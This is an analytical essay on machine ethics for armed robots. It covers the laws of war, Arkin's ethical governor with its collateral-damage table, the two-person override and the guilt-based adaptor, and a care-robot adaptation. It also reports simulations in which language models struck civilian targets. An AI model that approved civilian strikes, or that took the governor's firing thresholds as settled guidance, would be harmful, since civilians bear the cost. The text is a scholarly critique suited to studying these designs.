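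When a robot leaves a patient on the floor, its owners can switch it off and its makers can retrain it. This may prevent another accident, but it is punishment only if the robot can deserve it. An angry relative will want to blame someone who can understand what went wrong and be sorry for it, and in Véliz's view a machine that feels nothing cannot be blamed in this way. Whether a person must answer for the harm is a separate question, which is pressing when a weapon kills someone.

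Robots might also have moral standing, which means that harm to them would matter for their own sake. Robert Sparrow proposed a test for this in *The Turing triage test*. It starts from an emergency in which someone can save only one of two people, and replaces one of them with an AI. If the choice remains the same kind of dilemma, the machine has moral standing comparable to a person's. Moral standing does not depend on good conduct. Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of simple animals, which can feel pain but cannot make justified choices, so they can have moral standing without being moral agents. Conversely, a robot could have an excellent record with patients but no interests of its own.

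Calling a robot ethical can have practical effects even if the word means only that the robot behaves well. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who find a model's moral answers superior may accept harmful advice without question. Allen and colleagues asked whether artificial moral agents might weaken people's belief in the importance of human responsibility. Both effects could occur even if the robot has no mind. If nurses think of a robot as a good colleague, they may stop checking its decisions, and patients will then depend on how well it behaves.

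## The laws of war and rules of engagement as a robot's code

Designers of a military robot start with a written code, whereas designers of a care robot have to choose a moral theory or write their own rules. The military code exists because states have been agreeing on limits to war since the first Geneva Convention of 1864. In their 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin and colleagues proposed that this code could substitute for morality in an armed robot until engineers can build something better.

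### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules on attacks are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified it. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that rules on how to fight also exist as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states and can bind them without a treaty.

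Suppose an armed robot finds a rocket launcher in a farmyard. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duty of distinction, which is to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite advantage at the time. The launcher clearly qualifies, but the farmhouse next to it probably does not. Article 51 protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and Article 50 requires an attacker to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The robot may therefore target a farmer while he is loading the launcher, but not for walking past it.

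Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. Article 51 bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand rather than on the harm that results, so an attack that kills civilians can be legal if nobody could have known they were there.

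Article 57 also requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians less. The attacker must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) described this as a continuous duty, which usually lasts until the attack and sometimes into it. A robot that checked the farmyard at noon could not rely on that check an hour later. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, notes that Article 58 also requires each side to protect the civilians under its own control. The attacker's duties remain even if the enemy neglects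 this.

Article 41 forbids attacks on people who surrender, are prisoners, or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, describes how several Iraqis on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed American drone during the 1991 Gulf War. The drone was assessing the damage from a battleship's guns, and people were watching its pictures. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise the flags by itself, and whether machines can make such distinctions needs to be tested.

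### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement can forbid an attack that the laws of war allow. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, gives the official American definition of these rules as directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, American forces will start or continue fighting. The rules serve policy and military aims as well as the law. A government might forbid attacks on a lawful target to influence world opinion, or allow a unit on a training exercise to fight only in self-defence.

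Commanders may make rules of engagement stricter than the law but never more permissive. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) note in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* that some states permit less civilian harm than the law allows. In the farmyard, a commander might lawfully conclude that destroying the launcher justifies the risk to the two people in the house, but the mission's rules might forbid any attack expected to kill a civilian. The mission rule would be easier for a robot to apply because it doesn't require comparing lives with military advantage. But someone would still have to specify whether a 5% chance of killing one of the two people counts as "expected".

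Rules of engagement can also change what makes someone a target. In self-defence, American forces respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so they have to judge what people are doing. Once a competent authority has declared a group hostile, they may attack its members for belonging to it, unless the members are surrendering or too wounded or sick to fight. A robot would have to switch from interpreting behaviour to identifying membership, possibly overnight, because the rules can change quickly in the first days of an operation. It would also need separate orders, because rules of engagement do not assign missions or give tactical instructions.

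### The stand-in argument

The case that Lin and colleagues make for using this material as a robot's morality has four steps:

1. People disagree about general ethics, and no robot can yet carry out the leading ethical theories in full.
2. States have already agreed on the laws of war and written them down, and military authorities issue rules of engagement for each mission.
3. Military robots will have narrow tasks, such as patrolling a border, so they do not need a code for the whole of life.
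4. These laws and rules can therefore stand in for morality in a military robot, at least for now.

They add that an American robot would follow the American military's standards anyway, so its designers need not settle whether morality differs between cultures. In the long term, they prefer a hybrid robot with the trained character of a good soldier. They admit that even the interim solution is "much easier said than done".

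One advantage of this argument is that a lawyer can compare a robot's rules with a published text, which is impossible with a private theory of the good. The law also answers some of what Gips left open about whom to count. An attacker judging proportionality counts harm to the enemy's civilians but not to enemy soldiers who are still fighting.

### The military Turing test

Lin and colleagues want a robot to do at least as well as human soldiers, but don't require it to be perfect. They describe a "military Turing test" that a robot could pass by being as good as people at using no more violence than necessary. They would accept deployment once extensive tests showed that a robot's mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. This test resembles Allen, Varner and Zinser's comparative test more than Turing's original, because nobody has to mistake the robot for a soldier.

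They introduce the test while discussing proportionality, which they explain as using the least force that will achieve the military goal. That differs from the comparison in Article 51. Suppose the smallest bomb that can destroy the launcher would also kill twelve people in the farmhouse. A robot that used this bomb would use no more force than necessary, but the attack could still be illegal.

An average also leaves out how often an army uses its robots. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill 2 civilians per 1,000 engagements and robots kill 1. If the army fights three times as often because robots are cheap and safe to send, wrongful deaths rise from 2 to 3, even though robots do better than soldiers per engagement.

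The law may even hold a robot to a higher standard than a typical soldier. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on who is attacking. A soldier under fire may have two seconds to decide, while a robot with better sensors and no life to lose could often look again. The law would then arguably require it to do so.

Testing is also difficult, because a robot's error rate might not be reliably known until it has killed people. Lin and colleagues recommend long trials in artificial settings without people, followed by gradual deployment, but concede that a real battlefield may differ from any trial. They mention a semi-autonomous South African cannon that malfunctioned in 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14.

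### Standards and speed limits

The second step of the argument is only partly true. The laws of war are written down, but much of the text relies on standards such as "excessive" and "feasible", which require someone to judge the particular case. A computer can't apply these by comparing two numbers, as it can with a speed limit. Cole and colleagues point out that states also differ in their treaty obligations and in how they interpret the rules they share.

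Lin and colleagues ask whether an attacker may kill one high-ranking combatant if the attack also kills five civilians or causes $10 million in unnecessary damage, and say that a robot may need exact figures for how much harm is acceptable. An army could supply a figure, but no single figure would suit every case. Five civilian deaths might be excessive in an attack on a parked lorry but not in an attack on a launcher about to fire on a town. Whoever chose the figure would also have made the moral decision in advance, as the bank did when it set the cost of blocking a customer's card.

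They also concede that people will dispute how to read the law in particular situations, and that conflicts between duties will have to be assessed in light of more general moral principles. This damages the stand-in argument more than they acknowledge, because relying on the law was supposed to mean the robot didn't need those principles.

Lawyers disagree about whether a human must apply such standards. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which a machine might one day carry out as well as a person or better. He quotes the Red Cross's opposing view that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgements specific to the context. Jensen has a point, because a machine's careful analysis could protect civilians better than an officer's careless one. But Article 57 places its duties on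 those who plan or decide upon an attack. The speaker at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law thought that these duties fall on anyone with the authority and practical capability to take precautions, whatever their rank. An officer who sends out a robot has both, so delegating the analysis does not seem to remove the duty. Jensen's reading is also of little help to a programmer, who would still have to specify how the machine decides what is excessive.

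### Cases the rules leave open

Whether a military task is narrow depends on where the robot performs it. The US Navy's Phalanx is a gun that automatically detects, tracks and shoots down missiles approaching a ship. At sea, its targets are easy to define and few civilians are usually nearby. The US Army used a version on land in Iraq for nearly the same task, but civilian harm was a much greater concern there because fragments of a destroyed missile could fall on civilians.

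One way to keep the task narrow is to confine armed robots to areas of heavy fighting, sometimes called kill boxes, where civilians are assumed to have fled. That assumption can fail, as it did in the case of the border gun and the lost child. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no code can anticipate everything soldiers will meet in a complex setting, and that armies leave the rest to the soldier's best judgement.

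A robot without that judgement needs a default for situations its rules don't cover. According to *Rules of Engagement*, American commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, unless a specific measure restricts it. That is sensible for trained officers, but it would be safer to forbid a robot to fire unless a rule permits it, although this could leave soldiers without help in a situation the rules didn't anticipate.

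Legal conduct can also be wrong. The law generally lets a soldier kill an enemy conscript who is asleep in his tent, if the conscript has not surrendered and is not wounded. A human soldier might spare him out of pity, especially if his death would make no difference to the war. The law doesn't require the killing, but a robot that considered only the law would have no reason to hold back. Commanders could add a rule against killing sleeping conscripts, but they would have to think of the case in advance.

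The law on how to fight is also separate from the question of whether a war is justified, so robots could obey every article of the Protocol while fighting for an aggressor. Lin and colleagues reasonably hold that political leaders should decide whether to go to war, and claim only that legality is a "reasonable approximation" to morality in military situations. Legality is better used as a minimum standard for all robots than as a full substitute for morality.

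### Double effect and double intention

Hardly any war could be fought without foreseeable civilian deaths. To explain how such deaths can be permissible, Lin and colleagues turn to the doctrine of double effect, which Pereira and Saptawijaya had programmed for trolley cases. Its full version sets four conditions for an action with a bad effect:

1. The action is not wrong in itself.
2. The good effect comes from the action and not from the bad effect.
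3. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.
4. The person acting foresees the bad effect but does not intend it.

An attack on a military base where civilian cleaners work can meet these conditions, particularly if the attacker strikes at night when few of them are present. Bombing the cleaners' homes to frighten others away from the base would fail the second and fourth conditions.

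The philosopher Michael Walzer thought the doctrine too lenient, because not intending civilian deaths is easy. He required that attackers also intend to reduce the foreseen harm, even at greater risk to themselves. For example, soldiers might have to move closer to a target to be sure of hitting it and not the people nearby. Lin and colleagues object that Walzer does not specify how close they must go, or whether a pilot with accurate bombs must fly lower.

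The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that robots could meet Walzer's requirement more easily than people. Marchant and colleagues, who include Arkin, explain that a robot need not protect itself when it is unsure of a target, and that a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. The calculation behind the bank's cut-off for blocking a card shows why this matters. Here p is the chance that a figure in a doorway is about to shoot, V the loss if the attacker waits and the figure does shoot, and C the harm of killing a civilian. Firing has the lower expected cost when

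p > C / (V + C).

A soldier who values his own life as much as the civilian's would fire once p exceeded 50%. If losing a robot counts as a hundredth of a life, the robot should hold its fire until p exceeds about 99%. The law sets no such percentages, and under its rule on doubt a soldier may well need to be more cautious than this calculation implies. But the comparison shows how much more cautious a robot could be than a soldier.

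This advantage shrinks when the robot is protecting people. If the figure in the doorway could kill five soldiers standing behind the robot, V is five lives and the threshold falls to about 17%. Under American rules, self-defence includes defending other US forces in the vicinity, so a robot working beside soldiers would often be in this position. Lin and colleagues also ask whether robots should defend themselves because they are expensive. If an army decided that they should, civilians would lose some of the benefit.

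A robot probably would not literally satisfy Walzer's principle, since it may have no intentions and gives up nothing by taking a risk. This makes little difference to the person in the doorway. The commander could hold the second intention when he sends a robot close enough to check instead of ordering an air strike.

### Refusing an unlawful order

Lin and colleagues see another possible improvement in that a robot programmed never to violate the laws of war would refuse an order to do so, whereas soldiers, they write, "are trained to unfailingly follow all orders".

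This is a poor description of military training. Cole and colleagues note that every state must train its forces to comply with the laws of war, and since the Nuremberg trials a superior's order has not by itself excused a war crime. Elsewhere in their report, Lin and colleagues accept that people presume a human soldier can disobey, even when the punishment would be harsh. Their comparison makes more sense as a claim about behaviour under pressure. At My Lai in 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot villagers, but many took part in the massacre. A robot that reliably refused would have done better than those who took part.

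The claim is also hard to reconcile with their statement that a properly programmed robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally". Both can be true if the laws of war are standing orders that outrank the commander's, as Asimov's First Law outranks his Second. The robot would then refuse its lieutenant's order because it is obeying whoever controls its program. This would protect civilians from a murderous lieutenant, but not from a murderous government or an officer who gained access to the software. A massacre by soldiers requires many individuals to take part, and some may refuse, whereas a single change to the program might be enough to make robots commit one.

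In the hardest case Lin and colleagues describe, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are known to be hiding. The robot refuses because its sensors, which can see through walls, detect many children inside. The commander did not know about the children and gave what seemed a legitimate order. Lin and colleagues ask whether the army should defer to the robot or the officer, and they worry that letting robots refuse orders might encourage soldiers to refuse more often.

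Article 57 suggests a better response than refusing or obeying the order. The children's presence does not automatically make the attack illegal, but it could make the expected harm excessive, and an attacker who learns this must cancel or suspend the attack. The robot could therefore hold its fire and report what it has detected, so that the officer has to decide again with the new information. If it cannot reach the officer, continuing to hold fire is the safer default for the children, though not for anyone the insurgents are about to attack. Either way, something in the robot must be able to stop the weapon after a person has given the order. Arkin gave this job to his ethical governor.

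## Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin built the governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and they published the design in 2009. The US Army Research Office paid for it. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement.

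*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. That is generous, since a program at the 2005 AAAI symposium had already applied prima facie duties to informed consent. But the governor was an early and unusually detailed attempt to turn existing law into software.

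The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the actuators, which carry them out. It examines only proposals to use lethal force and can pass a proposal on, replace it with an acceptable one or suppress it. The controller therefore doesn't have to be ethical itself. In the simulations, it proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have proposals to stop. Arkin explained in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his full design also puts ethical limits on the controller's individual behaviours, so that fewer bad proposals reach the governor.

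### From a proposal to a decision

The robot's perception system classifies each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and estimates how certain the classification is. The governor combines this with maps and mission data to produce simple true-or-false statements, such as that the target is inside the area where the mission allows attacks. It recomputes these statements whenever the controller proposes an action.

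It then compares the statements with two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations, which require the robot to attack, come only from the rules of engagement. Each rule has a plain description for human readers and a logical condition for the computer. The condition for the rule on cultural property is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

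The first term means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, and the second that the target is near a cultural landmark. If both are true, the robot may not attack. The condition is broader than the description, which forbids attacks on cultural property itself, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. This makes it more cautious, but a programmer has to decide what distance counts as near.

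The governor permits an attack only if the proposal passes all of these tests:

1. Someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need.
2. The robot's certainty about the target reaches a threshold set for the mission.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. Among the options that would stop the target without breaking a prohibition, the governor can find one whose expected harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. It looks for the option with the least harm.

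If a rule forbids an attack, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the rule, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can revise the plan. If a target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot calls friendly forces to take the target prisoner. If the robot is not certain enough about a target, it could try to get a better look. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, contrast this with "shooting first and asking questions later".

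The fourth test is stricter than the law, which allows soldiers to attack a lawful target without requiring them to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot should need an obligation as well as permission, partly because explicit obligations make it clearer what its operator has accepted responsibility for. The test also gives the robot a safe default of holding fire when no rule applies. The sleeping conscript would be safe unless an obligation covered him, as a broad order to attack enemy soldiers would.

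The third test can fail because a prohibition stops the robot only if the robot has the relevant information. If its map omits a cemetery and its cameras do not recognise it, the condition about cultural landmarks is false, and the governor treats the site as unprotected. The certainty threshold for targets does not prevent this error, because a robot can identify enemy soldiers with 99% certainty without detecting that they are standing in a cemetery.

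### How much harm the governor tolerates

The last test depends on what Arkin and his colleagues call military necessity, meaning how important it is to the mission to put the target out of action. A human assigns this on a scale from 1 to 5. The governor estimates the harm an attack would do and looks up the result in a table:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
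| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers described these values as purely hypothetical. Raising a target from level 3 to level 4 changes nothing, because the two levels are identical. The table also doesn't specify how many deaths count as "low". The harm estimate covers damaged buildings as well as casualties, so somebody has to decide how much a building counts against a life before the governor can compare two options. This is Gips's problem of choosing weights, which the law does not specify.

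### A funeral and a convoy

The designers demonstrated the governor in a simulation of an armed drone flying a set route. The mission allowed the drone to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two marked zones. None of the expected targets was especially important, so the designers set military necessity at 2.

In the first case, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones. It identifies them with enough certainty, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor has evidence that the target is a group of soldiers, is inside the zone and is near a cultural landmark. The rule on cultural property therefore applies, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports why.

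The designers based this case on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, the governor reaches the same decision that people had already made without it, but only because the group is in a cemetery. If the same soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, the rule would not have applied and the governor would probably have let the drone attack. A human commander might have held back in both places out of respect for the mourners.

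In the second case, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true. The governor then searches for an acceptable way to attack. It rejects any position from which the attack would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition. It also rejects any that would damage the flats, because the harm would exceed what the table allows. It finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. At level 2 the table permits low collateral damage, so the governor permits the attack.

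The governor protected the soldiers because they were near a cultural landmark, but when the convoy was near the hospital, it ruled out only the positions from which an attack would damage the hospital. If the programmer had written the hospital rule like the landmark rule, the governor would have suppressed the attack, and the people in the taxi would have been safe. The law protects both kinds of site and doesn't obviously explain this difference.

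Both simulations worked as intended, but the designers had chosen the scenes, written the relevant rules and given the drone correct identifications. They called accurate identification "a major assumption" of the research. Three years later, Arkin and colleagues conceded that it was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that such a robot classifies people correctly when some fighters wear no uniform. The governor does not solve this problem, because it starts from the perception system's output.

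### The table and the law

The table resembles the proportionality test in Article 51 because it allows more harm when the target is more important. The search for the least harmful option also resembles what Article 57 requires of an attacker choosing weapons and tactics.

The bottom row conflicts most clearly with the law, under which civilian harm can be excessive no matter how important the target is. At level 5 the table permits high collateral damage and sets no upper limit, so the governor could approve an attack that killed a thousand civilians if no less harmful option would stop the target.

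The scale also measures something slightly different from military advantage. A person assigns a level to a target or a mission, but the advantage of an attack depends on the circumstances at the time. A convoy could be at level 2 both when it is taking rockets to a battle and when it is driving home empty. A commander could fix this by reassessing the level before every attack, but he would then be making much of the legal judgement himself, and the governor would only be applying it.

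The governor also has no way to choose a later time to attack, because it searches only through the available weapons, aiming patterns and positions. A human attacker might follow the convoy for two minutes until it left the taxi behind, and Article 57 could well require this if waiting was feasible. At level 1 the governor would have suppressed the attack at first, and the drone might have been able to attack later without harming civilians. At level 2 the harm is already acceptable, so the governor would allow the attack immediately.

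A larger table, with more levels and a column for the attack's urgency, could account for some of this, and military lawyers could choose better values than the ones three engineers made up as an example. But the table would still set how much harm is tolerated before anyone had seen the street.

### Operational or functional

Arkin and colleagues quote Allen, Wallach and Smit's call for self-governing machines that can assess whether their options are ethically acceptable, and claim that their design embodies the spirit of that call. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's design to illustrate a kind of autonomy that falls short of "moral autonomy", which, on its account, requires an agent to have motivation of its own.

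The governor does not fit the strict definition of operational morality that Lin and colleagues use, because it evaluates the consequences of its actions and works out which rules apply. The drone itself chose where to attack the convoy from, by comparing the harm that different choices would do to people nearby. Harm is a moral consideration, and the governor used it in a situation whose details its designers need not have known.

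The governor has very little functional morality, though, mainly its search for the least harmful option. The rest of its morality is operational, because people had already decided what to prohibit, what to require, how certain the robot must be, how much the target mattered and how much harm was tolerable. Like the care robot's weighted program, the governor can apply these decisions to new combinations of facts but cannot detect a consideration that people left out. If the enemy had forced prisoners to drive the convoy's lorries, the governor would treat them as part of the target unless the perception system had a class for them and some rule covered them.

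The governor cannot learn, which may be an advantage in a weapon. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that it therefore depends completely on people to adjust it. Arkin told Weng that he and his colleagues deliberately left learning out of the military system because they feared a robot would start to generalise in the field about whom it could attack. His reason seems stronger than the objection. If a care robot draws a wrong conclusion about when patients want their pills, a nurse can usually correct it the next day, but nobody can undo an attack on someone a robot wrongly took for an enemy.

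### The responsibility adviser

Arkin's design includes a second program, the responsibility adviser, which the operator uses before the mission. The operator logs in, and the adviser checks his authorisation and the date of his training. He chooses a mission and reads each obligation to use force, ticking a box to accept it. He then does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since he trained. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility, and the adviser passes the rules to the governor.

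In a small trial, an experimenter played an inexperienced user preparing two missions. One was the cemetery case, and the other came from footage in which a helicopter pilot receives an order to kill a wounded man. The adviser displayed the right rules both times, which shows that it can present the information. But a tick may not prove that a user understands the rules, because people can tick a box without reading the text. Arkin and colleagues were still testing whether the adviser makes people follow the laws of war more closely.

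The adviser also manages overrides. One person can stop the robot from firing immediately, using what Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as a "big red button". Two people are needed to make it fire against the governor's decision, and the system first shows them which rules they would be breaking. It then sends a message to military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

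The designers implement both kinds of override with the same logical operation, exclusive or, which reverses the governor's decision. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator presses the button to stop an attack that the governor has approved, and a moment later the governor detects a civilian and withdraws its approval. If the override is still on, it reverses the refusal, and the robot may fire. Two separate controls would avoid this problem, and the different rules for the two overrides suggest that the designers intended to have them.

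Many people would prefer no override on the robot's refusals. In a survey Arkin reports from the same project, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. More than half also found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

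### A number called guilt

The governor acts before an attack, while a third part of the design, the ethical adaptor, reacts afterwards. The adaptor keeps a running total that Arkin and his colleagues call guilt, though they make clear that the robot does not feel anything. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted, and the total rises if the damage is worse. As the total passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot cannot attack until people have reviewed its conduct or overridden the restriction, but it can still carry out reconnaissance.

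Arkin and colleagues work through a case in which the robot predicts no civilian deaths and no serious damage. Two civilians die, and a nearby building is badly damaged. The increase is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The first term in the brackets counts the two deaths, with a weight of 1 each. The second adds 50 because civilian deaths exceeded what the target's importance allowed, and the third adds 25 for excessive damage to buildings. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. The total passes the first threshold, so the robot loses its most destructive weapons. Its next attack kills more civilians, which raises the total to the maximum of 100.

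Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily, as placeholders, but the structure of the formula is odd whatever the weights. On a mission of high importance, the factor falls to 0.5 and the same deaths add only 38.5 points, although the harm to the civilians is no smaller. The robot's own assessment also adds nothing for harm it expected, because the formula compares the actual harm with the prediction. If the people in the taxi died as the governor had predicted, the total would not change unless a human criticised the robot.

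The adaptor is closer to a fault detector than to human guilt, since foreseeing a death and causing it anyway would usually give a person more reason to feel guilty. It detects when the robot's predictions have become unreliable and limits the damage the robot can do, which is useful when the robot is armed. The guilt total can only rise during a mission unless someone overrides it, so errors in the adaptor's estimates may disarm the robot too early or too late but will never give it back a weapon.

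### From the battlefield to the sickroom

Arkin later adapted the same design for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, and carers may mistake a blank expression for coldness or lack of interest. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (2014), Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen proposed a robot that would sit with the patient and carer and help them understand each other. They planned to reuse the guilt formula, with different inputs, to calculate empathy.

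Shim and Arkin describe the new governor in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. The military version only needs to allow or forbid an action, but a robot helping two people has to choose among several responses. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with six if-then rules. Four apply when the patient yells, swears, interrupts or stays silent for too long. The fifth applies if the patient leaves the chair before the session ends, and the sixth if either person is in danger. When the patient yells, for example, the robot turns its head towards the patient and may suggest that they calm down.

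An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules said that safety should come first and that the robot should not blame patients. The second comment identifies a real problem, because the rules were meant to protect the dignity of both people, but five of the six monitor only the patient. A carer could yell at a patient without triggering any rule, unless the robot classed the yelling as a danger. According to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers later ran the system on a humanoid robot, showed recordings to people aged 60 or older, and used their comments to improve the rules.

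### What became of the governor

The military project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng that the prototype "was not intended to be fielded" and that he hoped others would take up its ideas. He had earlier told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department.

Arkin proposed using such a system only for narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in intense fighting between states. He ruled out its use in modern counter-insurgency. Yet the cemetery funeral in his own demonstration comes from the war against the Taliban, a counter-insurgency in which fighters and civilians were often hard to tell apart.

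The idea of a separate component that checks a machine's actions has lasted better than the prototype. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) finds the idea very appealing and uses it in work on formal verification, and Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut borrowed the name for their robot arm. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) counts the governor among its closest predecessors, but criticises such designs for judging single actions or short plans instead of a machine's conduct over time. It proposes a cumulative measure called "mechanical guilt". The criticism is fair if the governor is considered by itself, but Arkin's adaptor already kept a running total of guilt in 2009. Arkin later turned to robots that choose between conflicting ethical theories, a project he outlined with Borenstein and Wagner in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019).

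Armies are now considering language models for planning and decision support, but these models have no table like Arkin's that people can read. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had to run military simulations to find out how much civilian harm different models would allow. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have replaced both, but an army choosing between models would still be choosing a level of civilian harm that nobody had written down. Arkin's table is crude and its bottom row is indefensible, but a military lawyer could quickly find that row and remove it before the robot took off.

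## Whether machines can tell civilians from combatants and judge proportionality

Arkin's governor relies on another system to identify the people in front of the weapon, and he conceded that no such system was good enough yet. He still believed robots would one day behave better than soldiers, partly because he thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle.

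### The soldier as the standard

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. It may one day have sensors that work through walls, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites research suggesting that this contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that a robot working beside soldiers could report their misconduct, which might deter some of it.

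Several of these advantages do not require a robot to choose its own targets. An unarmed robot could monitor soldiers, and a drone pilot in Nevada can use the same sensors without being in danger. Arkin points out that people have also misused remotely controlled drones, and that distance can make killing feel unreal. The main remaining arguments for autonomy are speed and the absence of emotion.

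A weapon without emotions could kill more civilians than soldiers do, or fewer, because fear makes soldiers fire too soon and pity makes them hold back. Arkin cites US Army interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. He treats this as a weakness in soldiers. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, notes in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that the research has drawn sharp criticism for its methods, but he thinks other evidence supports the general finding that many soldiers are unwilling to kill. A robot would have no such reluctance. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch gives the example of a child who points a gun at a soldier. Shooting the child might be lawful, but a soldier who thinks of his own children may look for an alternative.

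### What soldiers and Marines reported

Arkin's main evidence against soldiers is a mental-health survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006, which for the first time included questions about battlefield ethics. According to the Sun Journal, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part. Arkin reports these results among others:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
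| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which fits Arkin's argument about emotion.

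Soldiers' opinions about torture are weaker evidence of misconduct than their admissions of it. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reports that Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, thought good leadership had kept troops who approved of torture from acting on that view. She was right that approving of torture is different from torturing someone, but her claim that the troops had not mistreated anybody is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had. The true share may be higher because, as *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (Cooper, Newton and Yarvis) explains, each unit's own mental-health staff administered the questionnaire, and some soldiers may have hidden misconduct from people they would meet again.

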